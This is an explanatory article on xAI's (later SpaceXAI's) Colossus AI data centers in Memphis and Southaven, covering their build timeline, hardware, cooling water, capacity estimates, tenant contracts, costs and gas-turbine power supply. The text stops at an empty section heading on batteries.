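# xAI's Colossus supercomputer in Memphis: construction, expansion and power

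## What Colossus is and how the first data center was built in 122 days

Colossus is a group of AI data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, and across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Elon Musk's company xAI built them to train and run Grok, its family of AI models, and opened the first in 2024 in a disused Electrolux appliance factory. The name comes from the Colossus of Rhodes, an ancient Greek statue (Michigan Public, 2024). SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, and the business is now called SpaceXAI.

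SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of its paperwork for selling shares to the public, distinguishes a flagship data center on Paul R. Lowry Road in Memphis from a later group of buildings in Memphis and Southaven. The two are usually called Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centers, lists Anthropic, a rival of SpaceXAI, as the user of Colossus 1.

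A GPU (graphics processing unit) is a chip that does many simple calculations at once, which is most of what training an AI model requires. Nvidia makes every GPU in Colossus, and the first 100,000 were H100s. A training cluster is a set of GPUs on a fast shared network, so that all of them can work on one model. They exchange results continually, and one bad cable or chip can hold up the rest. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and measures how fast a site uses electricity. A megawatt-hour measures the amount used. A site that draws 150 MW around the clock uses 3,600 megawatt-hours a day. People usually give the size of a data center in megawatts, because the power supply has to meet demand at every moment.

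xAI wanted its own cluster because it had run short of working chips. Buntz (2025), in *How xAI turned a factory shell into an AI ‘Colossus’*, drew on a company livestream and reported that xAI had trained Grok 2 on just 8,000 GPUs. A looser retelling of the same event, Business Today's *The Birth of Grok 3*, has an engineer blaming cooling and power trouble for that ceiling, and Musk putting the effective number nearer 6,500. Hetzner (2024), in *Elon Musk’s just fired up Colossus*, gave about 15,000 for the same model. The higher figure may count chips that xAI had access to and the lower one chips that ran at once, but neither source explains the gap. On any of these counts, 100,000 GPUs was a jump of at least six times.

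xAI decided in April 2024 to build Colossus, according to the fan site TeslaMagz, which quotes the livestream. Hetzner reports that xAI raised $6 billion the next month and got a head start on hardware by taking chips that Nvidia had already delivered to Tesla, Musk's car company. The Stack's *Has Elon Musk's xAI broken a supercomputer deployment record?* estimates the price of each GPU at $30,000 to $40,000, so the GPUs alone would have cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

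### From an empty factory to a running cluster

xAI received quotes of 18 to 24 months for new construction, Buntz writes. The company looked for an existing building instead and chose the Electrolux plant, which had plenty of floor space and 15 MW of industrial power.

That was very little power for a supercomputer, and other accounts put the usable supply even lower. The supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood gives 8 MW as of July 2024, from a substation that could carry up to 50 MW. In Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's new world's fastest AI data center*, the chip analyst Dylan Patel put the actual draw from the grid at 7 MW, enough for around 4,000 GPUs. That is 1.75 kilowatts per GPU, well above the chip's own 700 watts, because servers, networking and cooling also need power. At that rate even 15 MW would run fewer than 9,000 GPUs, so xAI still had to find more electricity.

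Approval in Memphis came quickly. *Elon Musk selects Memphis for ‘world’s largest’ supercomputer site* (Morris, 2024) reported the choice of city on June 18, and Hetzner described "extreme haste" by city officials. *Musk Mucking Up Memphis* (2026), a law-journal piece, mentions unconfirmed talk that local officials signed non-disclosure agreements and objects that the public had no say.

An xAI engineer later said on a podcast that the company's land lease was technically temporary, according to a transcript by the newsletter writer expandmapping in *I think it's like for like carnivals*. The engineer said that state and local rules contain an exception for temporary changes to land, and that using it was the fastest way through permitting. The engineer guessed that the exception exists for carnivals and assumed the arrangement would become permanent at some point. This is one employee's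 recollection, hedged with "I think", so it is better evidence of how xAI approached permitting than of the rule's actual content.

xAI then rented what the building lacked. It leased gas-fired generators, the start of a long dispute over air permits, and about a quarter of the mobile cooling capacity in the United States, according to Buntz. Supermicro and Dell, two server makers, each supplied roughly half of the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers.

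xAI did not build a shell, and it started without waiting for a full grid connection or permanent cooling. Much of the remaining work overlapped. The hardware reviewer Patrick Kennedy visited during construction and saw crews hauling in power cables and racks coming online. His account, *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster* (Kennedy, 2024), describes four data halls of 25,000 GPUs each. Epoch AI's series lists Colossus 1 at the equivalent of 25,000 H100s on August 11, 2024, and 100,000 on September 2. The first figure equals one hall, which suggests that xAI brought the halls into service in stages.

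Engineers also had to get the chips to work together. Buntz recounts problems with mismatched firmware (the built-in software that starts a server), tangled network cables, and cosmic rays that flipped single bits of data and caused random errors. Engineers unplugged cables to find which parts of the cluster were unstable, and Musk recalled troubleshooting one firmware mismatch at 4:20 a.m.

### The machine, from server to cluster

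Kennedy's tour is the main published look inside the building. Supermicro sponsored it. Musk and his team allowed filming only of the Supermicro equipment, reviewed the footage in advance and had parts of it blurred, according to Data Center Frontier's *xAI’s AI Factories*. The tour is probably reliable on layout but unlikely to dwell on faults.

Each server holds eight H100s. A rack holds eight servers, or 64 GPUs, and xAI arranges the racks in groups of eight, or 512 GPUs. At that density, 100,000 GPUs would need 12,500 servers, a little over 1,560 racks and about 195 groups. These counts are approximate because the GPU totals are rounded; 49 full groups in a hall would hold 25,088 GPUs, not 25,000. The counts also assume that the Dell racks, which Kennedy could not show, hold as many GPUs as the Supermicro ones.

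Together, the 64 chips in a rack produce more heat than air can easily remove, so the servers use direct liquid cooling. Fluid runs through metal blocks that sit on the GPUs, CPUs and switch chips. Pipes bring cool fluid to each server and take the warm fluid away. At the bottom of the rack, a unit with pumps and a heat exchanger transfers heat from the rack's fluid loop to the building's water. The pumps and power supplies come in pairs, so technicians can replace a failed one without shutting down the rack.

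Some parts, such as memory and network cards, still need air cooling. Fans draw air through the server and push it out through a radiator in the rack's rear door, where water picks up the remaining heat. Each rack adds almost no heat to the room, so xAI could do without massive air handlers. This must have helped in a building designed for making appliances. Musk called the cooling design something "nobody's done at scale". The scale may well have been new, but Supermicro had shown a prototype of the server at a conference about a year before the tour.

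Each GPU has its own network card and its own Ethernet link of 400 gigabits per second. A ninth link connects the server's CPUs to a separate network, bringing each server's total to 3.6 terabits per second. xAI advertises 2.8 terabits and doesn't explain what it counts. The GPU network uses remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving either machine's CPU in every transfer.

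Many supercomputers use InfiniBand, a more specialized technology, to link their servers. xAI chose Ethernet, the standard behind ordinary office networks and much of the internet, in a version that Nvidia sells as Spectrum-X. In a large Ethernet cluster, separate streams of data can land on the same link and block each other. NVIDIA (2024) reported that Colossus lost no data to such collisions while training Grok and sustained 95 percent of its possible throughput, against 60 percent for standard Ethernet. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this comparison and published no test conditions. The 95 percent is its own measurement, but the 60 percent is closer to a general claim because Nvidia didn't describe any trial of standard Ethernet at Colossus.

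Public evidence doesn't settle whether all 100,000 GPUs form one machine. Igor Babuschkin of xAI called Colossus the biggest "fully connected" H100 cluster of its kind, but Lockwood repeats a rumor that xAI did not design the four halls to run as a single system. The answer affects how meaningful it is to call Colossus the "largest", because a model in training benefits only from the chips that can work on it together.

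### Cooling water and the recycling plant

Water carries heat from the building to chillers and then returns, so most of it recirculates. The site still needs a steady supply, presumably to replace what evaporates. Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), the city utility, estimated in 2024 that Colossus would require up to 1 million gallons a day. The water comes from the Memphis aquifer, which also supplies the region's drinking water.

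xAI's answer was to build a plant that would clean municipal wastewater for industrial cooling. The commitment was informal at first. A July 2026 letter to Musk from Frank Pallone (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, quotes the heads of MLGW and the local chamber of commerce as saying in 2024 that xAI was "verbally on the hook". The formal steps followed, and the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025) names the applicant as CTC Property LLC, an xAI affiliate, and the project as the Colossus Water Recycling Plant.

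The planned water recycling plant would cost $80 million and have a capacity of up to 13 million gallons a day. That is about 4.7 billion gallons a year, the figure Gwynne Shotwell gave for the company at the White House in March 2026. The capacity is thirteen times MLGW's 2024 estimate for Colossus because the plant would also serve other users. Hardiman writes in *XAI water recycling plant on indefinite pause* that without the plant, both xAI and the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power supplier, could keep drawing fresh water from the aquifer.

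The plant has not been built yet. xAI launched the project in October 2025, but on April 9, 2026, Musk wrote that finishing Colossus 2 had to come first. The restart date has changed several times since. In early June, company representatives told Pallone's staff that the delay would last four months, which implied a restart in August. Later that month, the mayor of Memphis announced that xAI had committed to resuming work by the first quarter of 2027, according to Wastewater Digest's *xAI commits to restarting Memphis wastewater recycling project in 2027*. The company promised in a September letter to restart in January, and city officials have since confirmed that month, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume*.

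### How fast was it?

The 122-day figure comes from a post by Musk on September 2, 2024. He wrote that xAI had brought its cluster of 100,000 H100s online that weekend and that the job had taken 122 days "from start to finish", which puts the start in the first days of May. *Our gigafactory of compute*, a page on xAI's website, also dates the groundbreaking to May 2024, but doesn't specify which event the 122 days are counted from.

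An early May start is plausible, even though Memphis wasn't publicly reported as the site until mid-June. Pallone says construction began in June, but he also says at least 16 gas turbines were on the site by June 12, which seems unlikely if the project had just begun. The 122-day count seems to exclude the April decision to build, and it's unclear whether it includes the search for a building.

The end of the interval causes more confusion, because The Stack reported the cluster as live in July, when training had only started. Patel estimated that month that grid power could support about 4,000 GPUs, with generators supporting an unknown number more, and according to Epoch AI only a quarter of the cluster was running in August. Counting to the start of training gives two to three months, but Musk counts to the day xAI declared all 100,000 GPUs online. Epoch AI gives exactly the same date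 as Musk's post, but it may well have taken the date from the post, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

The other well-known figure, 19 days, has been used in two ways. Musk used it first, telling the podcaster Jordan Peterson in July 2024 that "from getting hardware to beginning training, it was only nineteen days." Nvidia later described the same interval, from the arrival of the first rack on the floor to the start of training. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then said on another podcast that the 19 days covered everything from approval of the concept through construction to the first training, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang talks about Elon Musk building world's largest supercomputer*. That can't be right if the whole project took 122 days, so Musk's narrower version is the better one to use. Mann presents both men's statements in *Jensen Huang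 Hails Elon Musk and xAI for Building an AI Supercomputer*.

Huang also said that a supercomputer normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working, and xAI says it was told to expect 24 months. The 122-day build was much faster than either estimate, partly because xAI avoided or postponed some of the work. The estimates were for a new building, while xAI reused an old one and ran it on rented equipment before much of the permanent power supply was in place.

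The claim about the expansion is weaker. xAI says it doubled the cluster to 200,000 GPUs in 92 days. Added to the original 122 days, that makes 214, but its own timeline shows 276 days from groundbreaking to "full scale" in February 2025. Both figures can be right only if the 92 days began around the start of November, but NVIDIA said on October 28 that the doubling was already under way.

Epoch AI dates the 100,000-GPU milestone to September 2, 2024, and the 200,000-GPU milestone to February 17, 2025, 168 days later. The second date is one day before Buntz's article on the livestream, so it may be when outsiders learned of the expansion rather than when xAI finished it. If so, the actual gap was at most 168 days. xAI's timeline implies 154 days. Both figures are about five months, so 92 days can cover only part of the expansion.

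The 200,000 figure is also slightly imprecise. xAI's website lists 200,000 H100s in one place and 180,000 in another, while in September 2024 Musk planned for 50,000 of the total to be H200s, a successor chip with more memory.

In 2025 xAI added newer GB200 chips to Colossus 1. In *xAI's Colossus 2*, Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) counted roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s at the site that September, with a capacity of around 300 MW. Because a GB200 is considerably more powerful than an H100, Epoch AI converts mixed fleets into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match their computing capacity. On that measure Colossus 1 grew from 200,000 in February 2025 to 280,000 on July 22, which would make each GB200 worth about 2.7 H100s. The figure fell to 210,000 that autumn and was back at 280,000 by November 7; Epoch AI's data don't show why it dipped. Amazon's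 site for Anthropic at New Carlisle had passed Colossus 1 as the largest AI data center in June 2025, with 300,000 H100-equivalents.

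## Colossus 2: its buildings, chips and tenants, and how its size is checked

xAI was already preparing a second, larger data center in the south of Memphis by the time Amazon's site overtook Colossus 1. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center, with 1,246 MW of IT power and computing capacity equal to that of 1,475,000 H100s. IT power is the electricity the computing equipment can draw, including network and storage machines but not cooling. Much of the disagreement about the site's size arises because people use different measures of power or count chips that weren't running yet.

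### The buildings

The site began with a warehouse at 5400 Tulane Road, in the Whitehaven area of Memphis. Data Center Map's *xAI Colossus 2* lists the warehouse at 1 million square feet and the investment at $80 million, which also covered two adjacent plots totaling 100 acres. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, workers had begun clearing land beside the warehouse by February 28, 2025, and the first GPUs were running by October 19.

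Musk calls this building Macrohard, a joke at Microsoft's expense that is also the name of a software project. He reasons that companies like Microsoft don't manufacture hardware themselves, so AI should be able to simulate them entirely. Sherwood News tracked the building's rooftop sign in satellite images. The roof was blank on October 9, 2025, and the first large letters had appeared by October 11.

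By the end of 2025 xAI had also bought a warehouse on Stateline Road in Southaven, which it named MACROHARDRR. The Decoder's *xAI snaps up Mississippi warehouse for third massive data center* reported that conversion would begin in 2026. In June 2026, Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster* put the combined floor area of Colossus 1, Macrohard and MACROHARDRR at about 2.6 million square feet. Subtracting Macrohard leaves about 1.6 million for the old Electrolux factory and the Southaven warehouse.

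Musk said the Southaven expansion would bring xAI's total computing power to nearly 2 gigawatts (GW), or 2,000 MW, while Data Center Frontier described a planned $20 billion campus of 2 GW in Mississippi alone.

MiniHard stands beside Macrohard in Memphis. *Крупнейший в мире суперкомпьютер Colossus 2 Илона Маска* (Jin, 2026) reported in August that MiniHard was much smaller than the earlier buildings but would hold 220,000 GB300s. It took about five months to build, according to *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

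Musk announced two more buildings, Gun Range and Spam, in the autumn of 2026. Both are in Southaven, and the company wants them ready by the end of the year, according to ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* (2026). Gun Range occupies a newly purchased plot just south of the state line, where Knuhtsen and colleagues expect construction to take about four months. They also write that no data hall at SpaceX's newest sites had begun to rise by September 14. Four months from that date is mid-January, so the year-end target looks tight.

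People first used the name "Colossus 3" for the Southaven warehouse, xAI's third data center. On November 27, 2026, Musk gave the same name to a proposed campus in Cochise County, Arizona, for which SpaceX has requested up to 6 GW, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026).

### How outsiders estimate the capacity

Epoch AI estimates the size of Colossus 2 from its cooling equipment, because satellite images show the machines outdoors but not the GPUs inside. Nearly all the electricity a GPU uses turns into heat, so Epoch AI counts the cooling machines and uses a model of each type to estimate how much computing equipment they could cool. On September 8, 2025, it counted 121 air-cooled chillers at Tulane Road and estimated that they could support 200 MW, or about 1.65 MW each. By January the site also had a nearly complete array of large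 fans that release heat straight into the air.

The estimate also draws on drone images, permits, the visible power equipment and company statements. For Colossus 2 the most important statement is the S-1 share-sale filing, in which SpaceX describes three phases:

- about 110,000 GB200s with about 210 MW of "compute power", brought online in 91 days
- 110,000 GB300s with 220 MW, brought online in 64 days
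- a further phase, still incomplete when SpaceX filed on June 1, 2026, of at least 220,000 GB300s and over 400 MW

The 91 days can't cover all the work, because by Epoch AI's dates, 233 days passed between the start of land clearing and the first running cluster. The company's count probably starts in late July 2025, when much of the preparation was already done.

SpaceX doesn't define "compute power" in that passage. Epoch AI takes it to mean the power drawn by the GPU servers. Epoch's own figures for total IT power are about 14 percent higher at every phase, presumably to allow for network and storage equipment. For example, it lists 239 MW where the GPU servers draw 210 MW, and 490 MW for the first two phases, where they draw 430 MW. The estimates so far are as follows.

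| Date | IT power | H100-equivalents | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | 239 MW | 278,000 | $9.1 billion |
| April 6, 2026 | 490 MW | 556,000 | $18.6 billion |
| June 15, 2026 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | $35.8 billion |
| End of November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | not given |
| February 25, 2027 (projection from August 2026) | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 | $58.0 billion |

The first figure has strong independent support, because the chiller count gave nearly the same answer as the S-1. The June figure relies more on information from the company. Epoch AI calculated that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power equipment about 900 MW, both somewhat below the 946 MW that it lists. The images therefore confirm a very large expansion between April and June, but not the last 50 to 100 MW, or that every GPU was in place and switched on.

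The projection has a similar gap. Epoch AI expected new cooling arrays to raise the site's capacity to about 1,390 MW and mobile coolers to provide the rest of the projected total.

All of these figures are capacities, and actual use is lower. Epoch AI notes that large AI data centers typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. At that rate, the November figure would mean an average IT load of roughly 750 to 1,000 MW. Epoch AI counts buildings with a shared owner or operator as one data center if they are near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart), whether or not a network connects them.

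### Was it the first gigawatt cluster?

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch AI found that the site had enough cooling equipment for about 350 MW. Epoch's dated series estimates that the GPUs already in service on January 13 accounted for 239 MW of IT power, which is compatible with the site having spare cooling capacity.

The S-1 is the company's closest thing to a reply, and it doesn't support Musk's January statement. The Colossus 2 phases that SpaceX described as already online as of June 1 totaled 430 MW. Colossus 1 adds roughly 300 MW, for about 730 MW across both sites, and the January total can't have been higher unless the filing left something out. Musk may have been counting planned capacity or power supply. But his statement was wrong if it is read in the ordinary way, to mean that a gigawatt of computing equipment was running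 at Colossus 2.

SpaceX claims in the S-1 to have been the first company with a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster", meaning one whose chips can work together on a single training job. But the filing's figure of about 1.0 GW combines Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, which may never have worked well as one machine. Techyes' *SpaceX reportedly rented out Colossus 1 AI data center* quotes a Bloomberg report in which unnamed sources say the company had planned to train its most advanced models across three campuses. They say that connecting Colossus 1 to the other two, more than 10 miles away, caused latency (delays in passing data), which aging network equipment made worse. By the time of the filing, SpaceX had rented out Colossus 1, so the full gigawatt was no longer available to train a single model.

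Colossus 2 did get there later, and the date depends on the measure:

- **Total facility power**, which includes cooling, is 20 to 50 percent above IT power at large AI sites, according to Epoch AI. By this measure Colossus 2 was at most about 735 MW in April 2026 and at least 1,135 MW in mid-June.
- **IT power** was just short of a gigawatt in mid-June and well past it by the end of November.
- **GPU server power** was about 830 MW in June. If the 14 percent ratio still holds, it was about 1,090 MW at the end of November.

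Musk was therefore about five months early on IT power, and perhaps three or more months early on the most generous measure. In September 2025, Ontiveros and colleagues forecast that Colossus 2 would be the world's first gigawatt data center, and they may well have been right. But Amazon's New Carlisle site had also passed a gigawatt by the end of November 2026, at 1,037 MW, and a ranking for that month can't show which site reached a gigawatt first.

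### How many GPUs?

The S-1 allows a rough conversion between chips and power. Dividing 210 MW by 110,000 GB200s gives 1.9 kW per GPU, including its share of the server's power. The same calculation for the first 100,000 H100s, which SpaceX lists at 130 MW, gives 1.3 kW.

The three phases in the S-1 add up to at least 440,000 GPUs, while Musk's count for Colossus 2 is 550,000, a number also used by Cleanview, a company that tracks data center projects. For June 2026, 440,000 is the better figure, because 550,000 GPUs at 1.9 kilowatts each would need about 1,050 MW of GPU server power, more than SpaceX reported for both sites together. Musk's number probably included chips that the company had ordered or received but not yet switched on. The totals would match if the third phase had 330,000 GPUs instead of 220,000, which the S-1's "at least" allows, but the reported power makes that less likely.

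Musk's plan in September was much bigger. *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Morales, 2026) reported that the 660,000 additional GPUs would bring the total to nearly 1.44 million. That implies an existing total of about 780,000, the sum of Musk's 550,000 and the roughly 230,000 GPUs at Colossus 1.

The 660,000 more GPUs Musk planned would draw about 1,260 MW at the servers, at 1.9 kilowatts each, or about 1,430 MW of IT power with the extra 14 percent. Added to the 946 MW from June, this would take Colossus 2 to nearly 2,400 MW by the end of 2026. In August, Epoch AI projected 1,531 MW by late February 2027, two months later. That is 585 MW more than in June, enough for about 270,000 GPUs, or about 40 percent of the number Musk planned.

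The two forecasts probably cover different buildings. The projection depends on the completion of what Epoch AI calls Building 3, almost certainly MiniHard, and it predates the announcement of Gun Range and Spam. The 660,000 figure is exactly three times the 220,000 GPUs planned for MiniHard, so each of the three new buildings may be meant to hold 220,000. If so, Musk's plan would require all three to be full by December 31.

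It seems very unlikely that all 660,000 additional GPUs planned for Colossus 2 will be online by the end of December. The best available guide to progress is Epoch AI's end-of-November figure of 1,475,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's earlier estimates work out at about 2.5 H100-equivalents per GPU, which would put the site at roughly 580,000 GPUs. That is about 140,000 more than in June, or a little over a fifth of the planned increase. Measured from Musk's starting point of 550,000, the gain is only about 30,000. The site roughly doubled between April and June, so a late rush is possible, but on either count more than half a million GPUs still had to come online in December.

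### Who uses the machines

SpaceXAI trains its own models at Colossus 2, including Grok 5, which was in training there in May 2026. It also rents out a large share of its computing capacity, some of it to direct competitors.

Anthropic is the largest known tenant. According to the S-1 terms quoted in Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at both sites, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity ramped up. It has all of the first site, which Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts at 340 MW of IT power. Anthropic began using Colossus 2 in June, but its share of that site is less clear. Epoch AI also lists Cursor, a coding tool that SpaceX has since acquired, as a user.

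The Anthropic contract is usually valued at about $45 billion. But either side can end it with 90 days' notice, so at any time SpaceX can count on only about three months' rent, or $3.75 billion.

Google's contract is smaller and has more conditions. It covers about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, plus CPUs and memory, for $920 million a month from October 2026, according to The Dallas Express, which drew on the amended S-1. If SpaceX missed its September 30 delivery deadline, Google could leave after a one-month grace period or accept fewer GPUs at a lower fee. After December 31, either company can end the deal with 90 days' notice. The full fee works out to about $8,400 per GPU per month, or $11.50 an hour.

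Google's GPUs are probably in the Memphis area, because the two Colossus sites were the only AI computing facilities that SpaceX named in its S-1. The published terms don't confirm this, since they mention only "SpaceX data centers". Epoch AI didn't list Google as a user of Colossus 2 in August, but the full-rate period hadn't started then.

Together the two contracts are worth $2.17 billion a month, according to the calculation in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic and Google Are Paying SpaceX $2.17 Billion Every Month*. Bavto (2026) reports that SpaceX's chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, said the company had since contracted another $6.7 billion of cloud revenue over six months from October. ICT Business names Reflection AI, another AI developer, as a customer.

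The rentals have quickly increased SpaceX's AI revenue, which also includes Grok subscriptions and the social network X. This revenue was $818 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $2.6 billion in the second. It reached $7.6 billion in the third (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Three months of Anthropic's full fee would be about half of the third-quarter total.

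### What it cost

An earlier draft of SpaceX's S-1 put the cost of building the first two Colossus 2 clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The company removed the figure before filing, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. The article also suggests that SpaceX could recover its spending on AI infrastructure in less than a month.

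That is true only of the buildings and their equipment. At $2.7 million per megawatt, 430 MW costs about $1.2 billion, slightly less than one month of Anthropic's rent. Epoch AI estimates the full cost of the same two clusters at $18.6 billion, so the draft figure must leave out the chips, by far the most expensive part. The low figure may still show that xAI builds cheaply, but it is little help in estimating when the investment will pay off.

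SpaceX's accounts support the larger estimate. Its AI segment's capital spending was $12.7 billion in 2025, $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $15.8 billion in the second. The total, about $36 billion, is close to Epoch AI's figure of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2 in mid-June. The match is partly luck, because the segment also spends on other things and payments don't always fall in the same quarter as deliveries, but the scale of the estimate is clearly right.

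Johnsen claims a payback of less than one year, which is plausible if running costs are ignored. Epoch AI estimates that the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 cost $9.1 billion. Google's rent for the same number would cover that in about ten months, assuming it gets chips of similar price. Electricity, staff and repairs would lengthen the period. The exit clause is the bigger risk for SpaceX. If Google gave notice at the start of January 2027, it would have paid about $5.5 billion by the time it left, and SpaceX would need another tenant to recover the rest.

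## Where the electricity comes from: turbines, batteries and the grid

SpaceX can't rent out chips without electricity to run them, and at both sites xAI was ready to install chips long before the grid could power them. Utilities build slowly. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) plans to bring a 1.5 GW gas plant online by 2032 (DiGangi, 2026, *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff*). In Virginia, new data centers can wait more than five years for power, according to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*.

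xAI's answer was behind-the-meter power, electricity that a user generates for itself instead of drawing it from the public grid. Gas turbines mounted on trailers suit this purpose because they arrive nearly complete. Crews can often install them within days, according to an article on the investing site Webull, though connecting dozens of them takes longer. In Southaven, Epoch AI saw turbines in place but not fully connected on September 8, 2025. They looked connected by October 19.

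Waiting for the grid would have been expensive. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* cites Cleanview's estimate that AI data centers bring in $10 million to $12 million of revenue per megawatt each year. At that rate, a 1 GW site that opened a month late would lose roughly $830 million to $1 billion in revenue.

SpaceX's contracts imply a higher cost of delay. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 GPUs, which would need roughly 550 MW of IT power. That is about $27 million per megawatt a year, and the same calculation for Google's contract gives about $46 million. At those prices, a gigawatt would bring in between $2 billion and $4 billion a month. These figures are revenue, not profit, and a delay costs this much only if the chips have arrived and a customer is waiting. Still, they help explain why the company accepted generators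 that waste a lot of fuel.

### Colossus 1: from 8 or 15 MW to a disputed 300

The Electrolux factory's original grid supply of 8 to 15 MW was far too small for the cluster. Mobile generators began arriving in June 2024 and made up the difference.

TVA's board approved 150 MW for the site on November 7, 2024, according to WKMS's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024). Jeff Lyash, then TVA's chief executive, said TVA was obliged to serve and could not refuse the request from MLGW, the city utility, but could attach conditions. xAI agreed to install Megapacks, Tesla's container-sized batteries, and to show that it could cut its load within 30 minutes of a request from TVA, according to LPM's *At board meeting in Murray, TVA approves power agreement* (2024).

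By May 2025 a new substation, which converts high-voltage power to a lower voltage the site can use, was delivering the 150 MW, so xAI had run most of the cluster on its own generators for up to eight months. Energy Central's *Massive xAI Colossus supercomputer is now connected to new substation in Tennessee!* reported plans for a second substation that autumn, which would raise the grid supply to 300 MW.

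It's unclear whether Colossus 1 receives 300 MW. Cleanview believes it does, because satellite images appear to show that the second substation is complete. But in August 2026 the Memphis Commercial Appeal reported that MLGW was supplying less than 160 MW to Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together, according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026). Both figures could be right if the equipment can carry 300 MW and MLGW delivers about half of that. The Commercial Appeal's figure is better evidence of the actual supply, because a completed substation is only evidence of how much power the site can receive.

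In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the project, flew over the site twice and found 35 turbines. Cleanview counted 12 in a satellite image from May 13, 2026. At about 16.5 MW each, those 12 could generate about 198 MW.

Epoch AI puts the site's IT power at 340 MW, and cooling would bring demand to roughly 410 to 510 MW at full load. The turbines and a 300 MW grid supply would just about cover that. With only 160 MW from the grid, the combined supply would be about 360 MW, which might cover average use but not the peak.

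Estimates of the batteries at Colossus 1 also conflict. Tom's Hardware's *Musk’s Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries* gave 150 MW in 2025. Cleanview lists 168 Megapacks with 324 MW for May 2025, but 119 with about 120 MW in its description of the site a year later. Some units may have been removed, but that would explain only part of the difference, because Cleanview assumes about 1.9 MW per unit in the first figure and 1 MW in the second.

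### The power plant in Southaven

xAI generates power for Colossus 2 at a separate site, a former Duke Energy plant it bought in Southaven, Mississippi. It burns gas there and sends the electricity across the state line to the data center on Tulane Road. The data center has only a small domestic gas line, according to Cleanview, so it would have been a poor place for the turbines. The Southaven plant also came with high-voltage lines to a nearby TVA gas plant.

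A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and uses the hot exhaust to spin a generator. A combined-cycle plant also uses the remaining heat to make steam and drive a second turbine. The trailer-mounted machines in Southaven let that heat escape, so they burn about 50% more gas than a combined-cycle plant for the same electricity.

The number of temporary turbines nearly quadrupled in about a year:

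| Date | Turbines | Capacity | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | 18 | not given | Cleanview |
| Late 2025 | 27 | 495 MW | Cleanview; xAI gave the same number in January |
| May 2026 | 46 | not given | Mississippi's environmental regulator, MDEQ |
| Mid-May 2026 | 59 | about 1,300 MW | Cleanview, from satellite images |
| June 2026 | 60 | not given | MDEQ |
| July 2026 | 69 | about 1,775 MW | MDEQ; capacity from Scientific American |

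The two May figures probably differ because of timing. According to Gizmodo's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Nearly $3 Billion Investment in Gas Turbines*, the company added 19 turbines between late March and early May, which accounts for the increase from 27 to 46. Cleanview's count of 59 is only one below MDEQ's 60 for June. When the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued in April, it and its allies believed there were 33 turbines, based on older information.

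The 42 turbines added in 2026 are also larger, averaging about 30 MW each, compared with about 18 MW for the first 27. Actual output is lower than total capacity because operators need spare machines for breakdowns and maintenance, and gas turbines produce less power in hot weather.

xAI rented much of this equipment at first. Cleanview names Solaris Energy Infrastructure as the main supplier, with about 1,140 MW committed to xAI, or 67 percent of Solaris's order book. SpaceX has since started buying turbines. It disclosed in its S-1 that on April 30, 2026, it had agreed to buy mobile gas turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion. In the first quarter it had also signed purchase agreements worth $925 million through 2029. SpaceX later bought APR Energy, a Florida company that operates trailer-mounted turbines and diesel engines.

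The largest turbines are still on order. Cleanview lists five 380 MW turbines, 1,900 MW in total, from the South Korean manufacturer Doosan Enerbility, and Musk confirmed the order on X. Each would generate about as much as 23 of the 16.5 MW turbines at Colossus 1. Cleanview gives no delivery date, and Mississippi's air permit for the permanent plant doesn't cover the Doosan turbines.

That permit, which MDEQ issued in March 2026, allows 41 turbines:

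| Model | Units | Capacity of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Titan 130 | 17 | 16.5 MW | 280.5 MW |
| Solar Titan 350 | 16 | 35 MW | 560 MW |
| ProEnergy PE6000 | 8 | 50 MW | 400 MW |
| All | 41 | | 1,240.5 MW |

These machines are separate from the temporary turbines and would supply about 535 MW less than the 69 temporary ones could in July. According to Cleanview, none were in place in mid-May. MDEQ told Scientific American that at least 27 were under construction by July. There is no later public count of how many are running.

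### What the batteries do

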